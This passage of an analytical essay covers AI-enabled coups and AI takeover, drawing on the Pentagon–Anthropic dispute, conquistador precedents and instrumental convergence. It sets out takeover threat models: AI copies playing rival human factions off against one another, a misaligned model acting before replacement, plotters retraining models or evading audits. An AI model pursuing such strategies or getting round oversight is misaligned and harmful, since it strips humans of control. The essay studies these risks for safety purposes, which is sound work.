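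The parties disagree about why he did it. The Pentagon argues that a supplier's restrictions could make military operations fail. Anthropic says the government was punishing it for its views on AI safety, and that AI is not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons. In August a federal judge in San Francisco agreed that the government had retaliated unlawfully, and she struck down one of two designations (ABC News, *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'*, 2026).

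On 25 September an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the other designation, which rests on a different law. It rejected the claim of retaliation, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic has asked the full court to reconsider, Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) wrote on 20 November that the full court probably would.

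Whatever the courts decide, the dispute resembles General Xu's refusal more than the Alpha unit's, because the Pentagon had other suppliers. Klare reports that it brought in OpenAI and other companies to take over Anthropic's role. In such cases, one developer's refusal delays the government but can stop it only if the other developers also refuse or their models are much worse.

### The talks in Geneva

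There is not yet an international accord on lethal autonomous weapons. On 21 November 2026, a week-long United Nations conference in Geneva ended with an agreement to "elaborate" a possible one by 2028. Seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and Mexico, had proposed negotiating rules to prevent or limit killing by machines without human control, but their proposal failed. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) attributes the weak result to opposition from big arms producers such as the United States and Russia. The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose 128 members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a deal.

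A treaty under this convention would also do little about coups. The convention covers wars between states and civil wars, but it excludes riots and other internal disturbances. It probably would not apply if a government used armed drones against a demonstration in its own capital.

### Rival states, technicians and disobedient machines

If other states also built machine armies, one ruler would find it much harder to conquer the world. This would do less to protect people from a takeover within their own country, because foreign governments seldom go to war to reverse a coup, and most coups are over within days. A dozen states could each fall to a different dictator while their armies kept one another in check. The rivalry might make such takeovers more likely, since every government would have a reason to automate its forces quickly and leave safeguards for later.

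A machine army would also need suppliers and technicians, who could refuse to work, as Berlin's civil servants did in 1920. The US Air Force said in 2011 that keeping one Predator drone in the air for 24 hours took 168 people. Small drones need far fewer, but a large fleet would still depend on thousands of people. Their refusal would take effect more slowly than a soldier's, because drones that were already charged and armed could keep operating. Such drones could have done a lot of damage in the three days that the 1991 Moscow coup lasted. A technician who replaces motors in a distant workshop may also never learn what the drones did. The need for these workers is therefore a stronger protection against a long dictatorship than during its first week, and it would shrink as robots took over the repairs.

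Developers could instead design the machines to refuse some orders. In *Law-Following AI* (2025), Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues argue that developers should design AI agents to reject illegal orders, even from governments, so that nobody can staff a regime with "AI henchmen". In the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026, Anthropic similarly asks Claude to think of itself as one of the many hands that illegitimate seizures of power have always needed, and to refuse to help with them.

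If this kind of refusal worked, it might be a better check than human conscience. The Chinese authorities could replace one general with another, but if every copy of a model refuses, replacing one copy with another wouldn't help. But a plotter with access to the model could test thousands of wordings of an order on one copy until one worked, then give that wording to the whole army. Nobody could do that with a human general. A plotter who controlled the weights could simply train the model not to refuse.

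The law may also be unclear when it matters. The Moscow plotters claimed that Gorbachev was ill and that the vice-president had lawfully taken over. A copy whose only information came from its commanders might have treated the takeover as lawful.

There is a serious case against giving machines the power to refuse orders. The appeals court's majority described a "deeply sobering prospect of overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during important operations. An army that mistook a lawful order for an illegal one could stop fighting in the middle of an invasion, and because its copies share weights, they might all stop at once. An enemy would have a strong incentive to forge evidence that the orders were illegal. Many safety researchers also want AI systems to accept correction from people, and a system that judges whether its commanders are legitimate could wrongly decide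 that the people trying to correct it are not.

A copy that stops work and explains why leaves people in charge, but one that sabotages equipment or locks its commanders out has begun its own takeover, however good its reasons. Anthropic's constitution allows Claude to object openly but asks it not to undermine human oversight. This seems the right place to draw the line, although an entire army can decide a war just by stopping work.

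Relying on machines to obey perfectly is also risky for the person in command. A leader who had dismissed the human soldiers would have nobody left to call on if the machines turned out to have aims of their own. Anyone planning a coup with AI would therefore have to trust its loyalty, with no way to recover if they were wrong.

### Safeguards

Most of the safeguards below come from *AI-Enabled Coups*. Each one deals with only part of the danger.

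| Safeguard | What it would make harder | How a plotter might get round it |
|---|---|---|
| Train military and government AI to follow the law instead of one leader | Using a loyal machine force for illegal orders | Retrain the model or lie to it |
| Let independent experts audit models and their training | Hidden loyalties | Tamper with the model after the audit |
| Give several public bodies access to the strongest AI | Keeping a decisive advantage secret | Develop a better model in secret |
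| Buy military AI from several developers | Controlling every weapon through one flaw or hidden loyalty | Put all the systems under one commander |
| Require several people to approve large operations | Acting alone | Appoint loyal deputies |
| Keep people in posts that the force cannot do without | Ruling without anybody's consent | Automate those posts during an emergency |

Audits have had some success in a trial. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Anthropic researchers trained a model with a concealed aim and asked four teams to find it. The three teams with access to the model's weights and training data succeeded, but the fourth, which could only talk to the model, failed. An army that rents a closed model from a company would have only the fourth team's access unless its contract gave inspectors more.

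Requiring several people's approval is an old idea, but existing rules often apply it to carrying out an order rather than giving one. In the United States, at least two officers have to act together to launch a land-based nuclear missile, but the president alone can give the order. The officers can refuse, which is an informal check on the president. If machines took over their job, lawmakers would have to require a second person's agreement to the order itself to preserve a check on the president.

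## What the Spanish and Portuguese conquests show

In the early sixteenth century, small groups of Spaniards overthrew the two largest empires in the Americas, and a Portuguese fleet seized several of the most important ports around the Indian Ocean. Daniel Kokotajlo's *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover* (2020) argues that an AI system might take over in a similar way. In a talk that June, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, Kokotajlo, who later led the team behind AI 2027, described the view he was responding to, which he had heard from other researchers. They thought a new AI would start with very little money or equipment, so it could win only if godlike intelligence or technology made it stronger than the rest of the world combined.

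Kokotajlo wrote that he was not a historian, and that a few cases could suggest something about AI but not prove it.

### Three small expeditions

Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannon. The Aztec empire had several million people, and its island capital, Tenochtitlan, had more than 200,000. The emperor, Moctezuma, let Cortés into the city, and Cortés took him hostage and tried to rule through him. Then a Spanish force twice as large as Cortés's arrived to arrest him because his expedition was illegal. He left 200 men to guard the emperor, defeated the newcomers in a surprise attack and recruited the survivors. When he got back, the city was rising against the Spaniards. Moctezuma died in the fighting, possibly killed by the Spaniards, who escaped at night with heavy losses.

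Cortés attacked again in May 1521. By Kokotajlo's figures, he had about 1,000 Spaniards, 16 cannon, 13 boats and 80,000 to 200,000 local allies. The defenders had 80,000 to 300,000 warriors and 400 boats. Spaniards made up about 1 per cent of the army that took the city.

Francisco Pizarro entered the Inca empire in 1532 with 168 soldiers. The empire had perhaps 10 million people and was coming out of a civil war, which Atahualpa had just won against his brother. Pizarro arranged a friendly meeting with Atahualpa, ambushed his attendants and captured him. For months he gave orders through his prisoner, then had him killed and took the capital, Cuzco, with help from Atahualpa's Inca enemies. The Spaniards later installed Manco Inca as a puppet emperor, but he escaped and led a revolt. He destroyed four columns of Spanish reinforcements but couldn't retake Cuzco. The Spaniards did not fully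 control the region until 1572.

Afonso de Albuquerque usually had about a thousand Portuguese soldiers, and some of his opponents had more cannon than he did. He wanted to control trade between Asia and Europe by holding a few well-placed ports, and he took Goa in 1510 and Malacca in 1511. But in 1513 he failed to capture Aden, near the entrance to the Red Sea, and by the middle of the century large quantities of spices were again reaching Europe through the Red Sea. Kokotajlo therefore overstates Albuquerque's success when he writes that the plan was complete by 1513.

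### Kokotajlo's four lessons

Kokotajlo concludes that a small force can occasionally conquer a large region quickly, despite four disadvantages:

1. It has a tiny share of the world's resources.
2. Its technology, strategy and diplomacy are better than its opponents', but not by much.
3. It knows very little about the region when it arrives.
4. Its members are divided among themselves.

Cortés had to fight other Spaniards before he could finish his conquest, and Pizarro's men fought a civil war. Albuquerque took Malacca against a rival commander's orders and eventually lost his post because of his enemies at court.

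Kokotajlo accepts that technology mattered, but he doesn't think it fully explains the conquests. He asks what would have happened if Cortés had given all his equipment to 500 local warriors, trained them to use it and gone home. He doubts that they would have conquered Mexico, even though they would have known the country far better than Cortés did. He suggests that they would have lacked the Europeans' experience of conquest. Spain had already conquered the Canary Islands, and the Portuguese had spent a century taking ports along the African coast. Pizarro could also learn from what Cortés had done. The Aztec and Inca emperors had never dealt with Europeans and misjudged what they would dare to do.

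The thought experiment is less convincing if the 500 warriors come from Tlaxcala, a state that had stayed independent for decades while the Aztecs surrounded it. They knew the local politics, and with horses and steel swords they might have done rather well.

In his talk, Kokotajlo described military takeover as a "diplomatic process", in which a conqueror persuades people to obey. Each victory brings new allies for the next battle, so the conqueror never has to face everyone at once. A force that begins with 500 people needs fewer than eight doublings to reach 100,000. He also said a conqueror must offer a better "Schelling point" than rival rulers do. A Schelling point is a choice that people settle on without a formal agreement because each expects the others to choose it. An outsider can sometimes become that choice among neighbours who would never agree to follow one another.

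### Disease

Kokotajlo's essay says little about smallpox, and readers objected that Old World diseases were the main reason the conquests succeeded. In response, he added a caveat that his lessons might apply only "in times of chaos & disruption". He later withdrew it, saying that he had read three long history books and that his original claims were correct.

The timing in Mexico partly supports him. Cortés had already captured Moctezuma and allied with Tlaxcala when smallpox arrived in 1520. The disease then killed Moctezuma's successor and a great many of Tenochtitlan's defenders. It also killed many of Cortés's allies, but few Spaniards, because most Spaniards had survived it as children.

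Disease helped make Peru easier to conquer. An epidemic, probably of smallpox, killed the emperor Huayna Capac and his chosen heir in the 1520s, and two of his other sons then fought over the throne. Pizarro reached the winner, Atahualpa, just after his victory, when much of the empire still hated him.

Population loss alone cannot explain the Spanish victory. Even if disease had killed nine out of ten people in an empire of 10 million, almost 6,000 people would have survived for each of Pizarro's 168 men. But a state that has just lost its ruler, its heir and many of its officials is weaker than an intact state with the same population. Albuquerque succeeded without an epidemic, but he captured ports rather than empires. The caveat about chaos therefore seems worth keeping for the two American cases.

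The precedent would still be relevant to AI, because wars, pandemics and financial crises are common enough that an AI system could wait for one, and a sufficiently capable system might be able to cause one.

### The allies' war

In *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest* (2003), the historian Matthew Restall rejects the idea that a few outnumbered Spaniards quickly brought down great empires. The Spaniards had large numbers of Indigenous allies, and many Black Africans also took part. In its review, Publishers Weekly described the conquest he portrays as in many respects a civil war between Indigenous peoples.

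*Exorcising the Ghosts of Prescott from Conquest Historiography* (Dyck, 2024) reviews eight books on the conquests and explains how later historians have built on this work. Dyck thinks scholars have spent much of the past five centuries asking how a small group of Spaniards defeated such large armies, and that this question is misleading. The Tlaxcalans and others joined Cortés because he was useful for their own political goals. Restall now considers even the phrase "native allies" too centred on the Spaniards, since local leaders often started the alliances.

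Lanchester's square law gives a rough idea of how much these divisions mattered. Suppose a region has 200,000 warriors, and 1,000 invaders arrive who are each worth ten of them. If the region is united, the defenders will wipe out the invaders and lose only about 250 warriors. If it has already split into two equal sides, the same 1,000 invaders can decide which side rules. The side they join will have the strength of 110,000 warriors against 100,000, and will win with the equivalent of about 46,000 left.

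This account weakens Kokotajlo's claim that a tiny force conquered an empire. It fits well with his claim that conquest is a kind of diplomacy, although it leaves open which side was using the other. Kokotajlo asks why no local ruler exploited the divisions among the Spaniards and prevailed. Some tried, including Manco Inca, who sheltered several of the Spaniards who had murdered Pizarro and was later murdered by them. The Tlaxcalans got what they most wanted, the defeat of Tenochtitlan, and kept some privileges under Spanish rule. But they had helped replace a neighbour they knew how to resist with an empire that could keep sending ships.

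Restall also rejects the idea that the Spaniards won through superior communication and cunning. According to ICT, a news outlet that covers Indigenous affairs, he attributes the Aztec defeat to disease, local rivalries and Spanish steel. The Aztecs had a writing system and long experience of power politics. This is a problem for Kokotajlo's explanation, but knowing about a particular trick can still help someone against an equally clever opponent. Unlike Atahualpa, Pizarro knew that capturing an emperor had worked in Mexico.

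### How much the weapons mattered

The political scientist J. C. Sharman argues in *Empires of the Weak* (2019) that Europeans had no general military superiority between the late fifteenth and late eighteenth centuries. In his account, they got into Asia and Africa mostly by deferring to strong rulers, and disease helped them in the Americas. He disputes the "military revolution" theory, which many historians used to accept. It holds that constant wars in Europe produced better guns, tactics and states, which Europeans then used to conquer other continents. His article *Myths of military revolution* adds that European expeditions overseas lacked the features that defined the revolution in Europe, and that their success depended on local support.

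Sharman's argument is strongest in Asia. According to HistoryNet, Japanese armies of the late sixteenth century were as sophisticated as any in Europe, and China was too strong for Europeans to challenge on its own ground. Chinese fleets drove off the Portuguese in 1521 and 1522, a decade after Albuquerque took Malacca. In the Indian Ocean, however, Portuguese ships with heavy guns could beat most of the fleets they met. Unlike an army surrounded on land, a ship could also leave a battle that was going badly.

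The gap was wider in the Americas, where the local people had no horses or steel. Even there, the Spaniards' equipment had limits. In his talk, Kokotajlo pointed out that their early guns took two minutes to reload, and that many of the men gave up metal armour for Aztec cloth armour, which was more comfortable and almost as good. The Aztecs nearly wiped out the Spaniards several times.

Sharman's work partly supports Kokotajlo's argument and partly undermines it. If Europeans had no great military advantage, an AI might not need one either. But if they succeeded in much of the world by deferring to local rulers and trading on those rulers' terms, many of the supposed conquests were not conquests. An AI that gained influence this way would spend a long time deferring to humans and trading on their terms before any conquest like that of Cortés.

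### Conquests that failed

Kokotajlo denies that he picked only the successes. He writes that he expected to find a third conqueror from the same period, looked for one, and found Albuquerque, whom he had never heard of until the day he wrote the essay. He adds that the Aztec and Inca empires were the two largest in the Americas, so the Spaniards did not have a long list of failures against similar opponents. When a listener at his talk asked about failed conquistadors, Kokotajlo guessed that between six and twelve parties had wandered around the Americas, found little and starved.

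Finding a third success is some evidence of a pattern but can't show how often small expeditions succeeded, because he was looking for a success. Some of the failures are also evidence against the idea that experience explains the successes. Hernando de Soto had been one of Pizarro's captains in Peru and had seen the capture of Atahualpa. He took about 600 men to Florida in 1539 and seized local chiefs as he travelled. About half of his men survived, and he died without founding a colony or finding an empire to take over. Pánfilo de Narváez, the commander Cortés had defeated in Mexico, marched inland from the Florida coast in 1528 with about 300 men. Four of them eventually reached Mexico on foot.

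Pedro de Alvarado had fought beside Cortés and led campaigns in Guatemala. Dyck describes how many of Alvarado's people died crossing the snow-covered Andes when he tried to take the northern Inca lands in 1534. When he arrived, another Spaniard had already claimed Quito. In Venezuela, the Welsers, a German banking family, governed a colony for less than thirty years.

The Mapuche of southern Chile are a more serious test because Spain fought them for generations. Disi Pavlic's *Explaining outcomes of asymmetric conflicts revisited* examines why they held out when the Aztecs and Incas did not. The Spaniards had horses, steel, guns and sometimes thousands of Indigenous auxiliaries. Epidemics killed up to 80 per cent of the Mapuche. At first the Mapuche fought in large formations, partly as a religious ritual, and lost badly.

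The Mapuche then changed how they fought. They attacked in small squadrons that relieved one another, learned to ride, and built forts of their own. When the Spaniards burned their fields, they planted small plots in remote valleys and switched from maize to wheat, which they could harvest sooner. In December 1598, about 150 warriors found the governor of Chile asleep in an unguarded camp and killed him and his companions. The uprising that followed destroyed seven Spanish cities. Spain had to keep a permanent army on the frontier, and the Mapuche stayed independent until Chile and Argentina conquered them in 1883.

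Historians often say the Mapuche held out because they had no emperor whose capture would bring down the rest. Disi Pavlic thinks this is only part of the explanation, because most other peoples without a central ruler did not hold out. He emphasises that the Spaniards could not tell fighters from everyone else, and that Spanish cruelty turned almost the whole society against them. Many of the Mapuche who had cooperated with Spain deserted during the uprising, so the Spaniards lost the kind of local help that had been so useful to them in Mexico.

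These failures show that Kokotajlo's three cases are a poor guide to the odds of a single attempt. They don't refute his claim, which is only that such conquests are occasionally possible. For AI, the number of attempts may matter as much as the odds of each one. If ten independent attempts each had a 10 per cent chance of success, the chance of at least one succeeding would be about 65 per cent. In practice the defenders would learn something from each failed attempt, as the Mapuche did from their early defeats.

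### The East India Company

The English East India Company governed a far larger population than Cortés did, and for much longer. It began in 1600 as a trading company and hired guards for its warehouses. In the 1740s, rivalry with the French led it to build armies, mostly of Indian soldiers known as sepoys. At Buxar in 1764, about 7,000 of its troops beat nearly 40,000 opponents, according to the National Army Museum's *Armies of the East India Company*. The next year it forced the Mughal emperor to grant it the right to collect taxes in Bengal, India's richest province. Open's *The First Predator* reports that within a few years 250 company clerks, backed by 20,000 locally recruited soldiers, effectively ruled Bengal.

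The East India Company used taxes to pay for more soldiers, who conquered more people to tax. This is much like the growth Karnofsky imagines for a population of AI copies. *The Company's Sword* (Welsch 2022) reports that by 1805 the company had more than 150,000 troops, more than the British Army had. By the 1850s it governed two-thirds of the subcontinent.

Indians joined the company's army for good pay, pensions, land and a respected position, and some Indian states sent it troops as allies. Welsch points out that provinces such as Bengal and Hyderabad had grown stronger as the Mughal centre weakened, and rejects the old description of the eighteenth century as an age of anarchy. The company could therefore take over working systems of tax collection and recruitment. An AI system or its owner might similarly find it easier to capture a functioning government than to build one.

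The arrangement was never entirely safe for the company. John Malcolm, one of its officers, wrote in 1830 that its army "is our safety and our danger". The danger came from white officers as well as sepoys. In 1809, more than 90 per cent of the white officers in the company's southern territories mutinied against the governor.

By 1857 the Bengal Army had 135,000 Indian soldiers and 24,000 Europeans, according to the National Army Museum. That year many of its Indian regiments rebelled, and much of northern India joined them. Britain put down the revolt but depended on Indians to do so. Banerjee quotes the historian William Dalrymple's estimate that just over half the soldiers on the British side at the siege of Delhi were Indian. After the revolt, the British government ended the company's rule.

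AI systems could resemble the company, a small foreign group that governs through people it pays. Alternatively, the owners of an AI army could resemble the company, and the copies could resemble the sepoys. The second comparison should worry anyone who hopes to rule through machines, because the owners would be even more outnumbered than the British were. The company lasted as long as it did partly because its soldiers came from different regions and rarely acted together, and in 1857 most of the regiments in its other two armies did not rebel. An army of copies from a single set of weights might not have such divisions.

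### What this means for armies of copies

Cortés, Pizarro and Albuquerque all led the smaller group, whereas the argument about AI armies usually assumes that the AIs have the advantage in numbers. The conquests are therefore weak evidence that AI copies would win by outnumbering humans. They suggest a different danger, in which a few AI systems find human groups that already distrust one another and help one side win.

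Kokotajlo suggests picturing a war between humans with AI advisers and humans without them, rather than a war between humans and robots. In this scenario, the side with advisers wins, but by the end the advisers have somehow become the real rulers. They use the people who obey them to put down those who don't. He thinks better software for drones, missile defence, hacking, intelligence and propaganda might be all they need.

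Copying would help with this kind of diplomacy. Cortés could negotiate with only one city at a time, and he needed interpreters. A model could talk to thousands of parties, officers and companies at once, with a separate copy for each, and offer each one something different. The risk is that they might compare offers.

In this light, the 93 per cent of AI computing power that OpenAI did not control in late 2025 looks like a weaker safeguard. It belonged to rival companies and states, some of which might have preferred a deal with rebel copies to helping a competitor.

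The Aztecs lost despite their large numbers, after subjects and neighbours with grievances against them joined the invaders. A large population of AI copies might also lose. If the copies worked for rival owners or came from different developers, people could have similar chances to find allies among them. Kokotajlo expects AI systems to coordinate well enough to win even while competing fiercely, as the conquistadors did, but this depends on how far different models would cooperate.

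### Where the comparison breaks down

The differences between a sixteenth-century expedition and an AI system point in both directions.

| | The conquests | AI systems | Effect on a takeover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home base | Spain and Portugal were beyond the defenders' reach | Copies run in data centres that people own, power and repair | Harder |
| Physical force | Soldiers could fight and take hostages as soon as they landed | Software needs machines or human helpers | Harder |
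| Warning | The Aztecs and Incas had never dealt with Europeans | People have debated AI takeover for decades | Harder |
| Central rulers | Capturing one emperor could paralyse an empire | The world has nearly 200 governments, and most have a line of succession | Harder |
| Reinforcements | Ships took weeks or months to arrive | New copies start quickly if chips are free | Easier |
| Local knowledge | Cortés relied on interpreters and allies | Models already know many languages and much of history | Easier |
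| Intelligence | Both sides were human | Superhuman AI would be cleverer than any person | Easier |
| Disease | Most Spaniards had already survived smallpox | Copies cannot catch any disease | Easier |
| Dependence | The Aztecs had no need of the Spaniards | Companies, hospitals and armies may come to rely on AI | Easier |

The home base probably matters most for systems like those of 2026. Moctezuma could not have stopped Cortés by cutting off supplies to Seville, but a power company can cut off a data centre's electricity. This human advantage would weaken if a government protected the copies, or if the copies could run on machines that were hard to find.

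The difference in intelligence would matter more with superhuman AI than it did in these conquests. Kokotajlo argues that if an advantage as small as the conquistadors' was enough, a larger one would be more than enough. This is reasonable up to a point, but all three conquests were regional. Controlling a few ports or a single empire is a much smaller task than disempowering all of humanity, and even at their strongest the European powers never ruled the whole world.

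The Mapuche also had time to adapt, which people facing AI might lack. Nearly fifty years passed between the first Spanish settlements in their territory and the uprising of 1598. In that time a generation grew up with horses and learned how the Spaniards fought. In 2026, computing capacity for AI agents was doubling in less than six months, and developers were replacing their best models several times a year. People can use AI to study and resist other AI, just as the Mapuche used Spanish horses, but they might have only months to learn how.

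## Whether stronger AI systems would seek to dominate

An AI system strong enough to dominate humans would not necessarily want to. France could overrun Luxembourg in a day but shows no wish to do so. Cortés and Pizarro wanted riches and needed local people to mine silver and grow food, but an AI system capable of similar conquests might want neither wealth nor human labor.

### Why strong groups have exploited weak ones

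People who expect AI to dominate often argue from history. Between the sixteenth and nineteenth centuries, ships carried about 12.5 million enslaved Africans towards the Americas, and nearly 2 million died on the way.

Profit was the main motive for forced labor. The economist Evsey Domar argued in *The Causes of Slavery or Serfdom* (1970) that landowners turn to force when land is plentiful and workers are scarce, because free workers could leave and farm for themselves. From 1573 the Spanish made communities across a large part of the Andes send a seventh of their adult men to work in the mines.

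Where settlers wanted land more than labour, they tended to drive out or kill the people who lived there. In 1838 American soldiers began to force about 16,000 Cherokee out of the south-eastern United States, and perhaps 4,000 died. The Cherokee had farms, a written constitution and a newspaper, and in 1832 the Supreme Court had upheld their right to govern themselves.

Fear of rivals could start a war even with no prospect of gain. Thucydides blamed the Peloponnesian War on Sparta's alarm at the growing power of Athens. In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), the law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein cite this as a possible case of preventive war, in which a state that expects to fall behind attacks while it still can. They apply the same idea to AI.

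Ideas about superiority made exploitation easier to defend. *The Problem with Intelligence* (Cave, 2020) traces to Plato the idea that the cleverest should rule. Plato's pupil Aristotle held that a person without reason "is a slave by nature". Europeans later revived the argument to justify colonial rule, taking their ships and guns as proof that they had better minds and therefore a right to govern. Such beliefs probably did more to excuse exploitation than to cause it, but they also made it harder to stop.

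Strong groups have sometimes stopped dominating weaker ones even when they had the power to continue. In 1833 Britain's Parliament voted to end slavery in most of the empire and to pay slave owners £20 million, about 40 per cent of the government's annual spending. Moral campaigners and the enslaved people who had revolted in Jamaica deserve much of the credit. But Britain went on conquering territory for decades afterwards.

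### Which of these motives AI systems could have

An AI system would need human labour most early on, while people still repaired the data centres and made the chips. Once robots could do that work, people would be poor workers by comparison. Domar's reasoning implies that nobody would then bother to enslave them, because copies of the AI would have made labour cheap.

But an AI system with no use for human workers would also have no economic reason to keep them alive. In that case, the fate of the Cherokee is a closer parallel than the mines. Undark's *When Artificial Intelligence Gets Too Clever by Half* describes an analogy that Stephen Hawking used in 2015, in which engineers build a dam and flood an anthill. The engineers don't hate the ants or want anything from them. People and data centres both need land and electricity, so AI systems could compete with humans for them.

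Fear applies to AI systems more directly than greed does. People can switch an AI system off or retrain it, so people and a system with aims of its own would have reason to see each other as threats. Developers also replace their best models several times a year. Like Sparta facing a rising Athens, a misaligned model that expected a successor with different aims would have reason to act early, and it would have only a short time to do so.

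An AI system would not need to believe it was superior to do any of this. It might learn that belief from its training text, which includes much of what people wrote in defence of empire. But the text also includes arguments against empire, and developers can choose which attitudes to reinforce.

A desire for power can also have limits. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne point out that states seek power without destroying every competitor, perhaps because they care at least modestly about people elsewhere. An AI system that cared even a little about people might leave them a good deal if it gave up little by doing so.

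### The slaves' revolt

The analogy with slavery can also be reversed, with AI systems as the slaves. In Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.*, which opened in 1921, a factory mass-produces artificial workers and sells them around the world. Čapek called them robots, after a Czech word for forced labour. Governments arm the robots, who rise up and kill everyone except one builder, whom they spare because he works with his hands. The factory's director had hoped to prevent another revolt by making robots of different nationalities that would hate one another. After their victory, the robots find they can't make more of themselves because somebody has burned the only instructions.

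Real slave revolts seldom succeeded, even where enslaved people far outnumbered their owners. The great exception was the revolt that began in 1791 in the French colony of Saint-Domingue, where nearly nine-tenths of the population were enslaved, and led to Haiti's independence. The rebels had an obvious reason to fight, since their owners worked many of them to death.

The motive is much less obvious for AI. A model with no aim beyond finishing its task loses nothing by finishing it, however little its owner pays. The analogy fits only if AI systems have goals that their work prevents them from achieving. Whether AI systems can suffer is unsettled, but Salib and Goldstein argue that the danger doesn't depend on it, because a system that acts consistently towards a goal has a reason to resist its owner whether or not it feels anything.

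### Where the fear comes from

Several critics think the fear of AI domination reflects people's own attitudes more than the nature of machines. Cave argues that if a culture has long taught that the cleverest should rule, its members will expect cleverer machines to enslave them. He adds that the most vocal worriers have often been wealthy white men, who have the most to lose because their own position rested on a claim to superior intelligence. He offers this to explain the fear and doesn't claim to have refuted it.

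In a 2017 essay, the science-fiction writer Ted Chiang compared the AI that people fear to a company. New Savanna's *Ted Chiang on ethical blindness, capitalism and the rogue impulses* (2022) quotes the essay at length. Chiang was criticising Elon Musk's example of an AI that is told to pick strawberries and ends up covering the Earth with strawberry fields. He remarks that every technology start-up would like to grow exponentially and destroy its competitors the same way. He had wondered why such a brilliant machine would never ask whether its plan was a good idea, then realised that companies don't ask either, because the market doesn't reward their managers for it. Salon's *This visionary sci-fi author sees the destruction of human civilization* (2017) quotes his conclusion that Silicon Valley's capitalists had made "a devil in their own image". NDIAS's *Ted Chiang Publishes Article in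 New Yorker, Appears on Ezra Klein Show* reports a later interview in which he said that most fears about technology are really fears of how capitalism will use it.

In Scientific American's *Don't Fear the Terminator*, the neuroscientist Anthony Zador and Yann LeCun argue that people confuse intelligence with the drive to dominate because the two went together in our primate ancestors. Evolution gave animals a survival instinct, whereas engineers give an AI system its goals. LeCun also expects AI systems to keep one another in check. In a 2015 piece that UCSB (2023) reproduces, the psychologist John Tooby similarly wrote that people project "primate dominance dramas" onto AI, and that the danger is humans who use new tools to win their conflicts.

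Zador and LeCun use elephants to show that clever animals don't have to be domineering. Female elephants live in cooperative groups without clear hierarchies, although males do fight for dominance. This is good evidence that intelligence doesn't produce ambition by itself. But Zador and LeCun also say that robots would stay under human command even in a war between robot armies, and they give little argument for that.

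One reply is that AI systems will evolve after all. Dan Hendrycks argued in 2023 that natural selection needs only variation, differences in how well variants survive, and inheritance, and that competing AI systems will have all three. Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, answer that selection by breeders can outweigh competition. People bred dogs and cattle for docility, and companies can likewise select AI systems that customers find obedient. Boudry and Friederich accept that Hendrycks would be right about AI systems that "go feral" and reproduce without supervision. Even then, exact copies of a weight file would provide little of the variation that natural selection needs.

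None of these explanations can show that the fear is mistaken. Slate Star Codex's *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers* (2018) makes fun of Chiang's argument by applying it to fusion power. Fusion plants would resemble stars, but that doesn't mean nobody will ever build one.

The origin of a belief does affect how much weight to give the people who hold it. If technologists would fear intelligent machines whatever the evidence, their fear is weak evidence of danger, but their arguments still need an answer. The same applies to reassurance, which can have commercial origins. LeCun was Facebook's chief AI scientist when he wrote with Zador. Fears that come from colonial history are at least partly grounded in fact, because some stronger groups did dominate weaker ones.

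### Power as a means to other ends

The more serious argument is that an AI might seek power as a means to some other goal. Steve Omohundro in 2008, and Bostrom later, argued that almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources and without interference. An AI whose only goal was to calculate the digits of pi could use more computers, and it would have to stop if somebody switched it off. Bostrom lists five such means: survival, keeping its present goals, greater intelligence, better technology, and resources. He calls the tendency to pursue them instrumental convergence, and Zador and LeCun's article doesn't address it.

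A simple example shows why the argument is persuasive. Suppose an AI with unknown preferences has to choose between two doors. One leads to a single outcome, and the other leads to a room where it can pick any of 99 other outcomes. If each outcome is equally likely to be its favourite, there is a 99 per cent chance that it should choose the second door. Being switched off seems like the first door, because it leaves the AI with only one outcome.

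In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow uses decision theory to test the argument. He imagines a superintelligent agent whose desires are drawn at random from all possible desires, and asks whether it is more likely to choose some acts than others. He finds biases towards keeping more choices open, keeping its present desires and leaving less to chance, but no general bias towards survival, greater intelligence, technology or resources. Having more choices can go along with survival or power in a particular case, but it doesn't have to. He concludes that the biases give at best weak support to Bostrom's view that catastrophe is the default outcome.

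Gallow also distinguishes between what would be useful to have and what it makes sense to pursue. Being a billionaire would help him with many of his aims, but he isn't going to try to become one, because it would take a lot of time and he would probably fail. An AI whose only goal was to fetch a quart of milk as fast as possible would waste time by conquering anything first. Thorstad draws the same distinction in *What power seeking theorems do not show*.

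Other philosophers dispute different parts of the argument. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, deny that rationality requires an agent to preserve its goals. Goal preservation is the only item on Bostrom's list that Gallow supports. Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, questions whether existing accounts of what it means to "promote" a goal can support the argument.

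Gallow uses random desires to test a claim about rationality in general, but companies don't choose goals at random. They train agents to finish long, difficult jobs, in which money, access and uninterrupted time usually help, and also to follow instructions and stay within limits. In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry thinks the word "goal" misleads people because an evolved creature's goals are lasting drives tied to a sense of self, while a program's goals are narrow targets that depend on the context. This seems a fair description of a chatbot answering a question, but it fits agents less well as they work for longer without supervision.

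Whether an AI system would attempt a takeover depends heavily on how much of what it wants it can get without one. Suppose it gets a fraction *s* of what it wants if it makes no attempt, everything if a takeover succeeds, and nothing if one fails. An attempt makes sense only if the chance of success is greater than *s*. A system that gets 95 per cent of what it wants by being useful should attempt a takeover only if its chance of success is above 95 per cent. A system that wants most of the world's electricity for its own project gets almost nothing without a takeover, so even a 5 per cent chance might be enough. Greater ability raises the chance of success, so a system that was safe when it was weak might not stay safe.

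### Why trade might beat conquest

AI systems would have less reason to fight if they could get much of what they want by trading with people. According to the theory of comparative advantage, people would have something to sell even to a machine that does everything better, because the gains from trade depend on what each side gives up to do a job.

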